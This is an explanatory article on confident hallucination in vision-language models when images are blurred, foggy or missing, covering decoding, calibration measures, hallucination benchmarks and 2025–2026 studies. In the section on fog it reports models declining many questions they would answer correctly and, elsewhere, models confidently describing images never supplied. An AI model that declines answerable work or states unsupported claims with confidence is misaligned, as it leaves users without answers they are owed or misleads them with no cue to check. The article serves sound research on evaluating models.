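# Confident hallucination in vision-language models when visual evidence is weak: risks in deployment and decoding-time remedies

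## What is a confident hallucination, and when is visual evidence weak?

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and inspect medical scans. Their replies sometimes contain hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support, such as a mention of a knife on a table that has none. A confident hallucination is one to which the model assigns high confidence. A model can produce one from any image, but a blurred, dark or incomplete image provides less information to correct a wrong guess. Researchers use "confidence" in at least five senses, so they need to specify the measure when they describe a model as confident.

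### How a model turns an image into text

Most current vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists these parts for Alibaba's family of open models.

The vision encoder processes the image first. In the common design, which Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*, the encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers (a vector). A series of layers then mixes information between the vectors, so that each one describes its own square and some of its surroundings.

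The language model represents every token, a word or part of a word, as a vector of fixed length, and the connecting network converts the image vectors to that length. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes this step as a single matrix multiplication in the first version of LLaVA, an open model whose successor, LLaVA-1.5, appears in much of the research on hallucination. Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer network that also merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one. If the squares are 16 pixels wide, each merged vector covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a smaller object shares its vector with whatever lies next to it.

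The converted vectors go into the language model's input alongside the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the design of the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, describes them as entering the context like the embedding of any other token. Such a design does not force the next word to depend on the picture, and training determines how much the model uses it.

The language model then writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

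pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

A decoding rule picks one token from this distribution. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the options. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same image and question should give the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A developer can restrict the draw to the k most probable tokens (top-k) or to the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold p (top-p), and can set a temperature that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. The model adds the chosen token to its input and repeats the step until it produces a token that marks the end.

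The reader normally sees only the chosen tokens. Under greedy decoding, the word "knife" looks the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%.

### What counts as a hallucination

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" for text that conflicts either with the image or with established knowledge about the world. Describing apples as peaches conflicts with the image, while the survey's example of a conflict with general knowledge is mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. Research on confident visual errors deals mainly with conflicts with the image and sorts them by what the model gets wrong.

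*HalLoc* (2025), a paper on locating hallucinated words, gives definitions that would fit most other papers. An object hallucination names a thing that is not in the image. An attribute hallucination gives an object a wrong property, such as calling a brown shelf white. A relation hallucination gets the interaction or relative position of two objects wrong, such as placing a mirror above the sink when it hangs beside it. *HalLoc* adds a category for wrong descriptions of the whole scene.

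A language prior is an expectation that comes from text alone, and it can lead a model to name an object that isn't in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied an older captioning system that wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" under a photograph with no fork. The researchers also trained one model that received only the image and another that received only the preceding words of the caption. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The text model's top guess for the last word was "fork", which matched the caption.

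### What "confidence" can mean

Token probability is the most direct measure: the softmax probability of the token that the model actually produced. An answer of several tokens needs some way to combine the values. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, takes the plain average over the T tokens of the answer:

c = (1/T) Σₜ p(yₜ | earlier tokens, image, prompt)

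Averaging confidence across words can hide a doubtful one. If a model assigns 0.99 to each word in "There is a" and 0.60 to "knife", the average is still 0.89.

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the candidates at one step:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit of entropy, and a split of 90 to 10 gives about 0.47. Low entropy means the model strongly favours a few tokens. High entropy does not always mean the model is uncertain about the image, since it may be splitting its probability between two words for the same object, such as "cup" and "mug".

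A user can also ask the model, "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?", as many researchers do. The number it gives is its stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence in papers. The model generates this number token by token, just as it generates the answer. Ferdous suggests that in small models the number can become a stock reply.

To measure agreement, the tester samples several answers to the same question or rewords the question, then counts how often the answers match. Repeating an identical question under greedy decoding would be pointless because the answer would always be the same.

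Finally, confidence can refer to tone. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. By that standard, nearly every plain declarative sentence is confident, regardless of the probability the model assigned to it. They argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations. In their audit of text-model papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error.

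These measures can disagree about the same answer. Ferdous gave Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, 100 photographs of food under strong artificial glare, each with four possible labels, and the model got 87 right. Ferdous then tested how often each confidence measure scored a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Mean token probability reached 0.91 and stated confidence 0.69, though these figures are rough because only 13 answers were wrong. For text models, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of stated and token confidence reached opposite conclusions, and shows that which measure appears better can depend on how the comparison is set up.

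High token probability does not rule out a hallucination. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) took the quarter of object mentions with the highest output confidence and checked them against the images. Of these mentions, 13.9% were hallucinations for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 7.3% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### When visual evidence is weak

Visual evidence is weak when the image doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. This depends on the question as much as on the image. For example, a dim photograph of a kitchen may clearly show a table but not whether there is a knife on it. Visual evidence is commonly weak in four situations.

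- The image is degraded. Someone photographs a medicine label in a dark bedroom, and the dose comes out as a smear. Ferdous's experiments imitate six faults of phone pictures: heavy compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and loss of resolution.
- The object is small or hidden. The photograph is sharp, but the house keys are a few pixels on a far shelf, or lie mostly under a newspaper.
- The image is ambiguous. A clear close-up of white grains in a jar fits both salt and sugar, and a better camera would not decide between them.
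- The evidence is missing. A user asks whether there is milk in the fridge and sends a picture of the closed fridge door. In the extreme case the upload fails and the model receives no image at all.

The remedy differs from case to case. A new photograph in better light may make the medicine label readable, but identifying what is in the jar requires tasting it or checking the packet. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) also distinguish poor images from poor knowledge. They took pictures of plants, animals, celebrities and landmarks that a model could recognise and gradually corrupted them with blur, noise, compression and downsampling until recognition failed. They separated these failures from cases where the model could not recognise the subject even in the original picture. Asking for a clearer image makes sense when blur caused the error, but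 it does not help a model that cannot identify a rare moth in a perfect photograph. In that case, they suggest using a more capable model.

### A worked illustration

The numbers that follow are invented to show the mechanism. Suppose a user photographs a table set for dinner, with no knife on it, and asks whether there is a knife.

The log-odds of a claim with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the log-odds equal the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Log-odds simplify the arithmetic because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, adds the evidence in the photograph to the prior log-odds. Suppose the language prior for "there is a knife" is 90%, or +2.2 in log-odds.

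| Photograph | Evidence from the photograph | Total log-odds | Probability of "there is a knife" | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +2.2 | 90% | Yes (wrong) |
| Dark and blurred | −0.3 | +1.9 | 87% | Yes (wrong) |
| Clear view of the table | −4 | −1.8 | 14% | No (right) |

The dark photograph lowers the probability of a knife by only three points, to 87%. The model's "yes" is wrong and confident because the photograph carried little information and the prior determined the answer. The correct answer for the clear photograph, "no", has a probability of 86%, so nobody could tell from the two numbers which answer rested on the picture.

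The 87% may be well calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence figures match its success rate. If nine in ten tables of this kind have a knife on them, 90% is a sound guess about such tables in general, but the user asked about one particular table.

The sum is only a way of thinking, since a real network does not keep prior and evidence separate, but it does help to distinguish weak evidence from evidence that the model fails to use. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six deliberately chosen examples that Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B all answered wrongly with a softmax confidence above 0.99. The relevant evidence was visible in every image, but removing that region hardly changed the answer, so better lighting would not have helped. In the table's terms, the photograph should have contributed −4, but the models behaved as if it contributed 0.

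### What POPE, CHAIR and AMBER measure

Three tests supply most of the hallucination scores in this field.

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) built it from 500 everyday photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. They chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection (popular), or from objects that often appear with those in the picture (adversarial). If the picture shows a plate, a question about an absent fork is harder than one about an absent giraffe. The version now in common use has 27,000 questions about images from three collections, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*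 (2025).

POPE reports accuracy, precision, recall, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the share of "yes" answers. The share of "yes" answers is worth checking first, because a model can reach an F1 in the high sixties without using the image. In 2023, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question, which gave it 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7. Li and colleagues call such models "over confident", but they are referring to the tendency to answer "yes" and not to the probability a model assigns to its answer, which POPE does not record.

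CHAIR scores free-form image descriptions for hallucinated objects. Rohrbach and colleagues match the words of a caption, including synonyms, to a list of 80 object types, then check each mentioned object against human labels and captions for the same image. CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. One of their example captions mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, but the image has no bench, so the caption scores 0.33 on CHAIR-I and 1.00 on CHAIR-S.

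CHAIR scores depend on how the request is worded. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the captions grew by about 40% and CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A method that only shortens the output can therefore appear to fix hallucination. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes the current practice of asking for a detailed description and allowing up to 512 tokens.

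*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines both approaches on 1,004 images. The model describes each image and answers 4,924 questions about whether an object exists, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations, where "relation" means only whether two objects touch. For the descriptions, AMBER reports an average CHAIR-I and the share of responses with any hallucination (Hal). It also lists, for each image, absent objects that a model is likely to imagine there, and reports the share of all mentioned objects that are on this list (Cog). Cover is the share of the real objects that the model mentioned, so it is low for a model that avoids hallucinations by mentioning almost nothing. The overall AMBER score is the average of 1 − CHAIR and the F1 on the questions. AMBER computes that F1 on questions whose right answer is "no", so it is not comparable with the F1 in POPE.

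AMBER includes only images with clear content and excludes those that were too hard to label, so a good score mainly reflects performance on clear images. Like the other two tests, it treats a hallucination made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99% confidence.

### Why an error that looks certain is a different problem

A hedged wrong answer and a confident one affect the user differently. Suppose the medicine label from the dark bedroom gives a dose of 50 mg. One model replies that the label is hard to read and may show 5 mg, and another replies that the dose is 5 mg. Both are wrong, but the first reply prompts the user to check the label again in better light, while the second gives, in the words of Kim and colleagues, "no cue to check".

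The same holds when software rather than a person receives the answer. Ferdous points out that a system can pass a doubtful answer to a human, but that this safeguard fails when a wrong answer comes with high confidence. A rule that referred every answer below 80% confidence to a person would have missed the knife answer, which had 87% confidence.

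## How do confident errors differ from uncertain ones?

An answer can be right or wrong, and the model can give it high or low confidence, so there are four cases. Suppose a pharmacy's app reads medicine labels from photographs. It accepts any reading whose confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a pharmacist.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right reading** | The app accepts it | The pharmacist confirms it, which costs some time |
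| **Wrong reading** | The app accepts it, and the error reaches the patient | The pharmacist has a chance to correct it |

An error rate counts confident and uncertain errors alike, although only the confident ones pass a confidence threshold. Researchers therefore use measures that combine correctness with confidence, most commonly expected calibration error and AUROC. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

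### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. The tester sorts N answers into bins by confidence, for example from 0.9 to 1.0. For each bin b, the tester works out the average confidence, conf(b), and the share of answers that are right, acc(b). The ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, n_b:

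ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

A score of 0 is perfect. The vertical bars remove the sign of the gap, so the ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If 70% of the answers in a bin are right, an average confidence of 0.9 and one of 0.5 both produce a gap of 0.2.

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. If it gives 100 answers, each with 95% confidence, about five will be wrong.

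### AUROC

AUROC measures ranking. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence. Ferdous's comparison of token probability and stated confidence used this measure. Papers on hallucination detection often use entropy instead and count how often the wrong answer has the higher entropy, so a higher score is still better.

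AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but could change the ECE a great deal.

### A worked example with 200 answers

Suppose a model gives 200 answers. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 100 of them, and 80 of those are right. It assigns 0.60 to the other 100, and 60 of those are right.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
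|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0 |

Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. All of it comes from overconfidence in the first group.

Pairing each of the 140 right answers with each of the 60 wrong ones gives 8,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 80 × 40 = 3,200 pairs. The two are tied in 80 × 20 + 60 × 40 = 4,000 pairs, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400, or about 0.62.

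A confidence gate that accepts answers scoring above 0.9 and refers the rest to a person would stop all 40 uncertain errors but none of the 20 confident ones. The error rate among accepted answers would be 20%, down from 30% for the full set, and a person would have to check 100 answers, 60 of which were right. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the 20 confident errors have the same score as the 80 right answers the gate accepts.

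Recalibration doesn't remove these errors either. If a developer lowers the top score from 0.95 to 0.80, the ECE falls to 0, but the AUROC stays at 0.62 because the order of the answers has not changed. The upper group still contains the same 20 wrong answers, though its score now matches its 80% accuracy. In the extreme case, a model could assign 0.70 to all 200 answers. Its ECE would be 0, since 140 of the 200 are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so the score would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

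### Hallucinated words have higher entropy on average

When describing images, vision-language models tend to be more uncertain when they name hallucinated objects than when they name real ones. In *First Logit Boosting*, Ha, Baek and So (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe the AMBER images and recorded the entropy of its next-token distribution at each noun. The average was 1.948 for 2,949 nouns that named something in the image and 3.265 for 589 hallucinated nouns. If these figures are in bits, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens for the real objects and ten for the hallucinated ones.

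The averages don't show how many hallucinations had low entropy. If 100 of the 589 hallucinated nouns had an entropy of only 0.3 and the other 489 averaged 3.87, the overall average would still be 3.265. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* provides direct evidence of confident errors, since it found hallucinations among the most confident object mentions. Some decoding methods intervene only when entropy is high, so they would miss these hallucinations.

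Entropy also depends on grammar. Ha and colleagues found an average entropy of 3.190 for nouns that follow "a", close to the figure for hallucinated nouns, and 2.001 for nouns that follow "the". This is possibly because "a" usually introduces something new, so many words could come next, while "the" often refers to an object already mentioned. But of the nouns after "a" that the researchers could label, 853 were real and 248 were hallucinated. An entropy threshold low enough to catch most hallucinations would therefore catch many accurate words too.

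Other signals may separate the two groups better. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) compared several ways to tell real from hallucinated object words in descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. A score based on how the model spreads its attention over regions of the image had a higher AUROC than entropy, token probability or the margin between the top candidates. Output confidence evidently misses some information in the model's internal processing.

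### Fewer hallucinations, worse calibration

A model can make fewer errors than its predecessor and still have less trustworthy confidence scores. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a test called PRE-HAL to evaluate two open models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2, and one from 2024, mPLUG-Owl3. PRE-HAL asks multiple-choice questions about images, with two to four options each. The questions cover perception, such as identifying an object, and reasoning, such as working out how two people in a picture are related.

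| Model | Hallucination rate | ECE | AUROC of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.66% | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.71% | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 14.38% | 0.48 | 0.44 |

mPLUG-Owl3 hallucinated least and had the worst calibration. Huang and colleagues conclude that it reduces hallucination at the cost of more overconfidence, but their figures do not support that explanation. In any bin, the overconfidence gap can be at most the share of wrong answers, which it reaches when confidence is 100%. Added up over all the bins, overconfidence can therefore contribute no more to the ECE than the overall error rate. If the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers, that limit is about 0.14 for mPLUG-Owl3. At least 0.34 of its ECE of 0.48 must come from underconfidence, meaning right answers with scores that were too low. For LLaVA-1.5, the same calculation gives at least 0.11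 of 0.35.

Huang and colleagues do not name the confidence measure behind these scores, so it is hard to tell whether the models had low confidence or the measure understated it. The result is good evidence that models can make fewer errors without becoming better calibrated, but it does little to show that newer models are more overconfident.

Two of the three entropy AUROCs in the last column of the table are below 0.5, which means that wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones in those cases, the reverse of what Ha and colleagues saw in image descriptions. Ha and colleagues measured entropy at a single noun, while Huang and colleagues summed it over the whole reply, so the length of the reply affects the total. Length cannot be the full explanation, because dividing by it still gave AUROCs of 0.26, 0.44 and 0.41. A team that wants to use high entropy as a warning sign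 should check that wrong answers have higher entropy than right ones for its own model and task.

Huang and colleagues' detector measures conflict among the features in the model's final layer. Its AUROCs for the three models, in table order, were 0.59, 0.67 and 0.58. When they set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers, it caught only 16% to 21% of hallucinations. Comparing several sampled answers to the same question had higher AUROCs on LLaVA-1.5 (0.65) and mPLUG-Owl3 (0.68), but requires running the model repeatedly.

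### Certain errors despite knowledge

A model can be certain of a wrong answer because it has learned something false, but experiments on text-only models show that this can also happen when the model is able to give the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for such cases in three steps in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025).

1. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling.
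2. They asked the same questions after a short preamble. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test, and the text contains small deliberate mistakes.
3. When the model now gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that token and the runner-up, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

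An answer counted as certain if it scored above a threshold, which was chosen to minimize the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still scored above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Because the threshold already minimized that total, raising it to catch more wrong answers would have pushed at least as many right answers below it.

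Models made errors with higher certainty after further training to follow instructions. About 20% of the errors of Mistral-7B, an open language model, had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Google's Gemma 2 made errors with as much certainty at 27 billion parameters as at 9 billion, and sometimes with slightly more.

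For the instruction-tuned Mistral on one set of questions, the child and student preambles produced the same certain errors more often than chance would predict, so these errors were not random noise. Of the certain errors found with either preamble, 36% occurred with both, compared with 8% for same-sized random selections of errors. However, the 10% to 40% is a share of errors that the researchers provoked by picking preambles that tend to cause them, so it doesn't show how often certain errors occur in ordinary use.

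*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, sorts wrong answers by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain. Both certain and uncertain errors can occur with or without that knowledge. Errors made with certainty despite having the knowledge accounted for 9% to 43% of cases in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The researchers used steering, which shifts a model's internal activations towards truthful answers, to check that their tests detected knowledge. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only a model that already has the answer. It corrected up to 22% of the errors where the tests had found knowledge and less than 8% where they had not. This supports the division between the two groups, although steering left most errors in the first group uncorrected.

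Neither study used images. The closest visual parallels are the near-certain errors in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*. In both settings, the information needed for the right answer was available, but the model's failure to use it could not be told from its confidence.

### Should "hallucination" mean only confident errors?

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed a strict definition under which a model that replies "I don't know", or labels a wrong guess as a guess, is expressing uncertainty rather than hallucinating. They also surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination in text models. Of these, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

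The usual definition of hallucination includes uncertain errors as well as confident ones. Huang and colleagues count any discrepancy between the image and the text as a visual hallucination, regardless of the model's confidence. In Kim and colleagues' audit of 91 text-only papers, 36 defined hallucination as any factual error, 19 as a departure from a source document and four as an inconsistency within a response.

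The choice of definition changes the score. Suppose a model describes the dinner table from the earlier example, which has no knife on it, and writes "there may be a knife beside the plate". CHAIR counts a hallucination because the word "knife" appears, while the strict definition counts none because the reader has been warned. But the strict definition is easy to game, because a model that put "I'm not sure, but" in front of every sentence would never be counted as hallucinating. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting expressed uncertainty as a separate figure, which would expose such a model. Keeping the wide definition and publishing a confidence score with each error would give much the same information and keep older benchmark results comparable.

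### Errors that rewording can fix

Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors into two types. They ask the model the same question in 30 paraphrases that add no hints, with several instructions and five decoding settings. If any combination produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation.

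The first name comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The wording of the question keeps them from using what they know. The errors that Simhi and colleagues provoked with their preambles are similar, since the model could answer the question without the preamble. Confabulation is a clinical term for false memories that fill a gap.

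Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using text-only inputs. Correction methods that rely on uncertainty fixed 29.5% of the semantic illusions they acted on and 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside information fixed about 20% of confabulations. Detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest hallucination scores to questions in the "expressed uncertainty" group, where a warning is least necessary.

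One could object that the result is circular, because confabulations are by definition the errors that persist when the question is reworded. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that do no rewording. This reply is less convincing for methods that change decoding, because the test that defines the two types of error also changes the decoding settings.

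The labels also depend heavily on which prompts the tester tries. When the prompt did not invite doubt, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. If the model never answers a question correctly but admits doubt under any one of the tested prompts, the question is labelled as expressed uncertainty. The user who asked the original question may still have received a wrong answer with no sign of doubt, which is the danger the strict definition was meant to capture.

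An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers even one paraphrase of the question correctly. For a typical question in that group, only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases worked, and a user who doesn't already know the answer has no obvious way to tell which ones. Testing more paraphrases can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit. They found that about ten paraphrases give fairly stable labels.

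### Failing to see and failing to know

With images, an error can persist through every rewording because the image is unreadable rather than because the model lacks knowledge. If a label is too smeared to read, no paraphrase will recover the dose. The rewording test would classify a confident misreading as a confabulation, for which Kim and colleagues suggest outside knowledge or retraining, but the user needs a sharper photograph.

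Vo and colleagues' distinction between poor images and poor knowledge covers this case. They count a subject as recognised if the model answers yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If the model recognises the subject but answers the question incorrectly, they repeat the question with the subject's name in it, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" The table applies both schemes to four invented errors that the model repeats confidently under every paraphrase that adds no hint.

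| Error | Rewording test | Vo and colleagues' category | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads a blurred landmark that it knows from clear pictures | Confabulation | Visual-evidence failure | Clearer photograph |
| Misidentifies a rare moth in a sharp picture | Confabulation | Unknown entity | Help with identification |
| Recognises an actor but gives the right birth year only when the question names the actor | Confabulation, because the name is a hint | Unrecallable fact | Name the subject in the question |
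| Recognises a palace but never gives the right city | Confabulation | Unknown fact | Supply the fact |

The third row is common, covering between 13% and 21% of the questions across four open vision-language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Vo and colleagues' scheme separates causes but ignores confidence, so it gives a hesitant wrong answer and a confident one the same label. Kim and colleagues' scheme has the opposite gap.

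A low probability may show that a model's answer is doubtful, but it gives almost no indication of whether a better photograph would help. Vo and colleagues tested whether the probability a model assigned to its answer could separate pictures they had degraded from pictures of subjects unfamiliar to the model. This method averaged 33.2 out of 100 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to groups of unequal size, while random guessing scored 31.4. A simple classifier using the model's internal representation of the image reached 97.0, though only on artificial damage such as added blur and noise.

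## What happens to a model's confidence when the image is poor or missing?

A confidence gate can catch errors on poor images only if the confidence score falls as the image gets worse. In 2026 experiments on small open models, thick fog reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing, while average confidence mostly stayed between 0.7 and 1. Larger commercial models from 2025 often described an image in detail when the user hadn't supplied one. How often they did this varies widely between tests, partly because the prompts are worded differently and only some offer a way to decline.

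### Confidence in thickening fog

In October 2026, Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs of outdoor scenes. They measured its strength by the visibility V, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. An object at distance z keeps the fraction

t = 0.02^(z/V)

An object 14 metres away, about the typical depth of these scenes, keeps 42% of its contrast when visibility is 62.5 metres, 3% when it is 15.6 metres and 0.1% when it is 7.8 metres. These visibilities are approximate because the distances are estimates from a separate model whose scale the researchers could not check.

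The researchers drew a red box around one object in each foggy picture and asked the model to choose what was inside it from four options. They recorded the model's stated confidence and the token probability of its chosen option, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four options add up to 1. In separate runs, they added a fifth option for declining, worded either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". The results for Qwen3-VL-2B (2 billion parameters) were as follows.

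| Visibility | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |
| Plain grey image | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 45% |

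In the thickest fog, the model did no better than random guessing among four options. Its confidence was almost the same as for a plain grey image, so it produces a token probability of roughly 0.8 even with no visual information.

The other four models lost accuracy over a similar range of visibility. The next table compares clear images with foggy ones at 1.95 metres of visibility. Gemma-4-E2B ran on only 600 of the photographs and Qwen3-VL-4B on 400.

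| Model | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.99 → 0.25 | 1.00 → 0.81 | 0.95 → 0.90 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.99 → 0.31 | 1.00 → 0.84 | 0.95 → 0.61 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.98 → 0.24 | 0.98 → 0.68 | 0.90 → 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.96 → 0.29 | 1.00 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.85 → 0.25 | 0.70 → 0.38 | No readable number |

SmolVLM2's token probability fell roughly in step with its accuracy, though it was too low even on clear images. Stated confidence fell substantially only in Qwen3-VL-4B. Asking for a low confidence number when the image was unclear did not help. On a subset of 300 photographs, Qwen3-VL-2B's average stated confidence in the thickest fog was 0.96 with that instruction and 0.90 without it.

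Fauzan and Surya compare the visibility at which accuracy falls halfway to chance with the visibility at which confidence does. For the four models other than SmolVLM2, they report that token probability lags by a factor of at least 6.2. This figure is misleading about timing. Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence starts to fall at the right time but stops falling far too soon. Its token probability is still 0.82 on a grey image, so even thicker fog would probably not have lowered it to about 0.63, the halfway point to chance. If the grey-image score is used as the floor instead, the halfway point is 0.91. The model reaches that at a visibility of about 15.6 metres, slightly before accuracy reaches its own halfway point at 12.4 metres.

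A strict confidence threshold does not solve this. On images with visibility of 15.6 metres or less in fog or simulated water, only 45% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers with a token probability of at least 0.9 were right, compared with 50% for InternVL3.5-2B and 46% for Gemma-4-E2B. As the fog thickened, token probability also stopped reliably ranking right answers above wrong ones. For Qwen3-VL-2B, its AUROC fell from 0.98 at 62.5 metres to 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres, where right answers were little more than lucky guesses.

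A standard robustness test would not have revealed the problem. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificial image corruptions, grades fog from 1 to 5. Fauzan and Surya estimate that these grades correspond to visibilities of roughly 110 down to 55 metres. In that range, all five models were still within five percentage points of their accuracy on clear images.

### Whether the model declines depends on the question

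Giving models an explicit option to decline to answer worked better than asking for a confidence score. At 7.8 metres, the two Qwen models, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B chose "the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% to 97% of questions. Changing the option to the vaguer "I don't know" made little difference to Gemma-4-E2B but cut Qwen3-VL-2B's rate from 85% to 53%. In simulated water, Qwen3-VL-2B never chose "I don't know" for more than 30% of questions.

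At intermediate visibility, a model that is allowed to decline can turn down many questions it would answer correctly. At 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 74% of questions correctly when it had to answer, but it chose "too unclear" for 64% of them when that option was available. Because 26% of its forced answers were wrong, it must have declined at least 38% of all the questions despite answering them correctly when forced. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of questions about perfectly clear images, which makes the option useless for that model.

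The results changed completely when the researchers asked a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the object inside the red box a car?" In the thickest fog, the two Qwen models, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B answered "no" almost every time, with average token probabilities from 0.92 to 1.00. They could also answer "too unclear", but did so for at most 1% of questions. Half of the questions named the right object, so half of these confident answers were wrong. Fauzan and Surya suggest that "no" reflects whether the object is visible to the model, which would explain why a hidden object leads to a confident "no" instead of "too unclear". POPE uses the same type of question, so a model's POPE score on poor images may be a poor guide to whether it would decline a question with several options.

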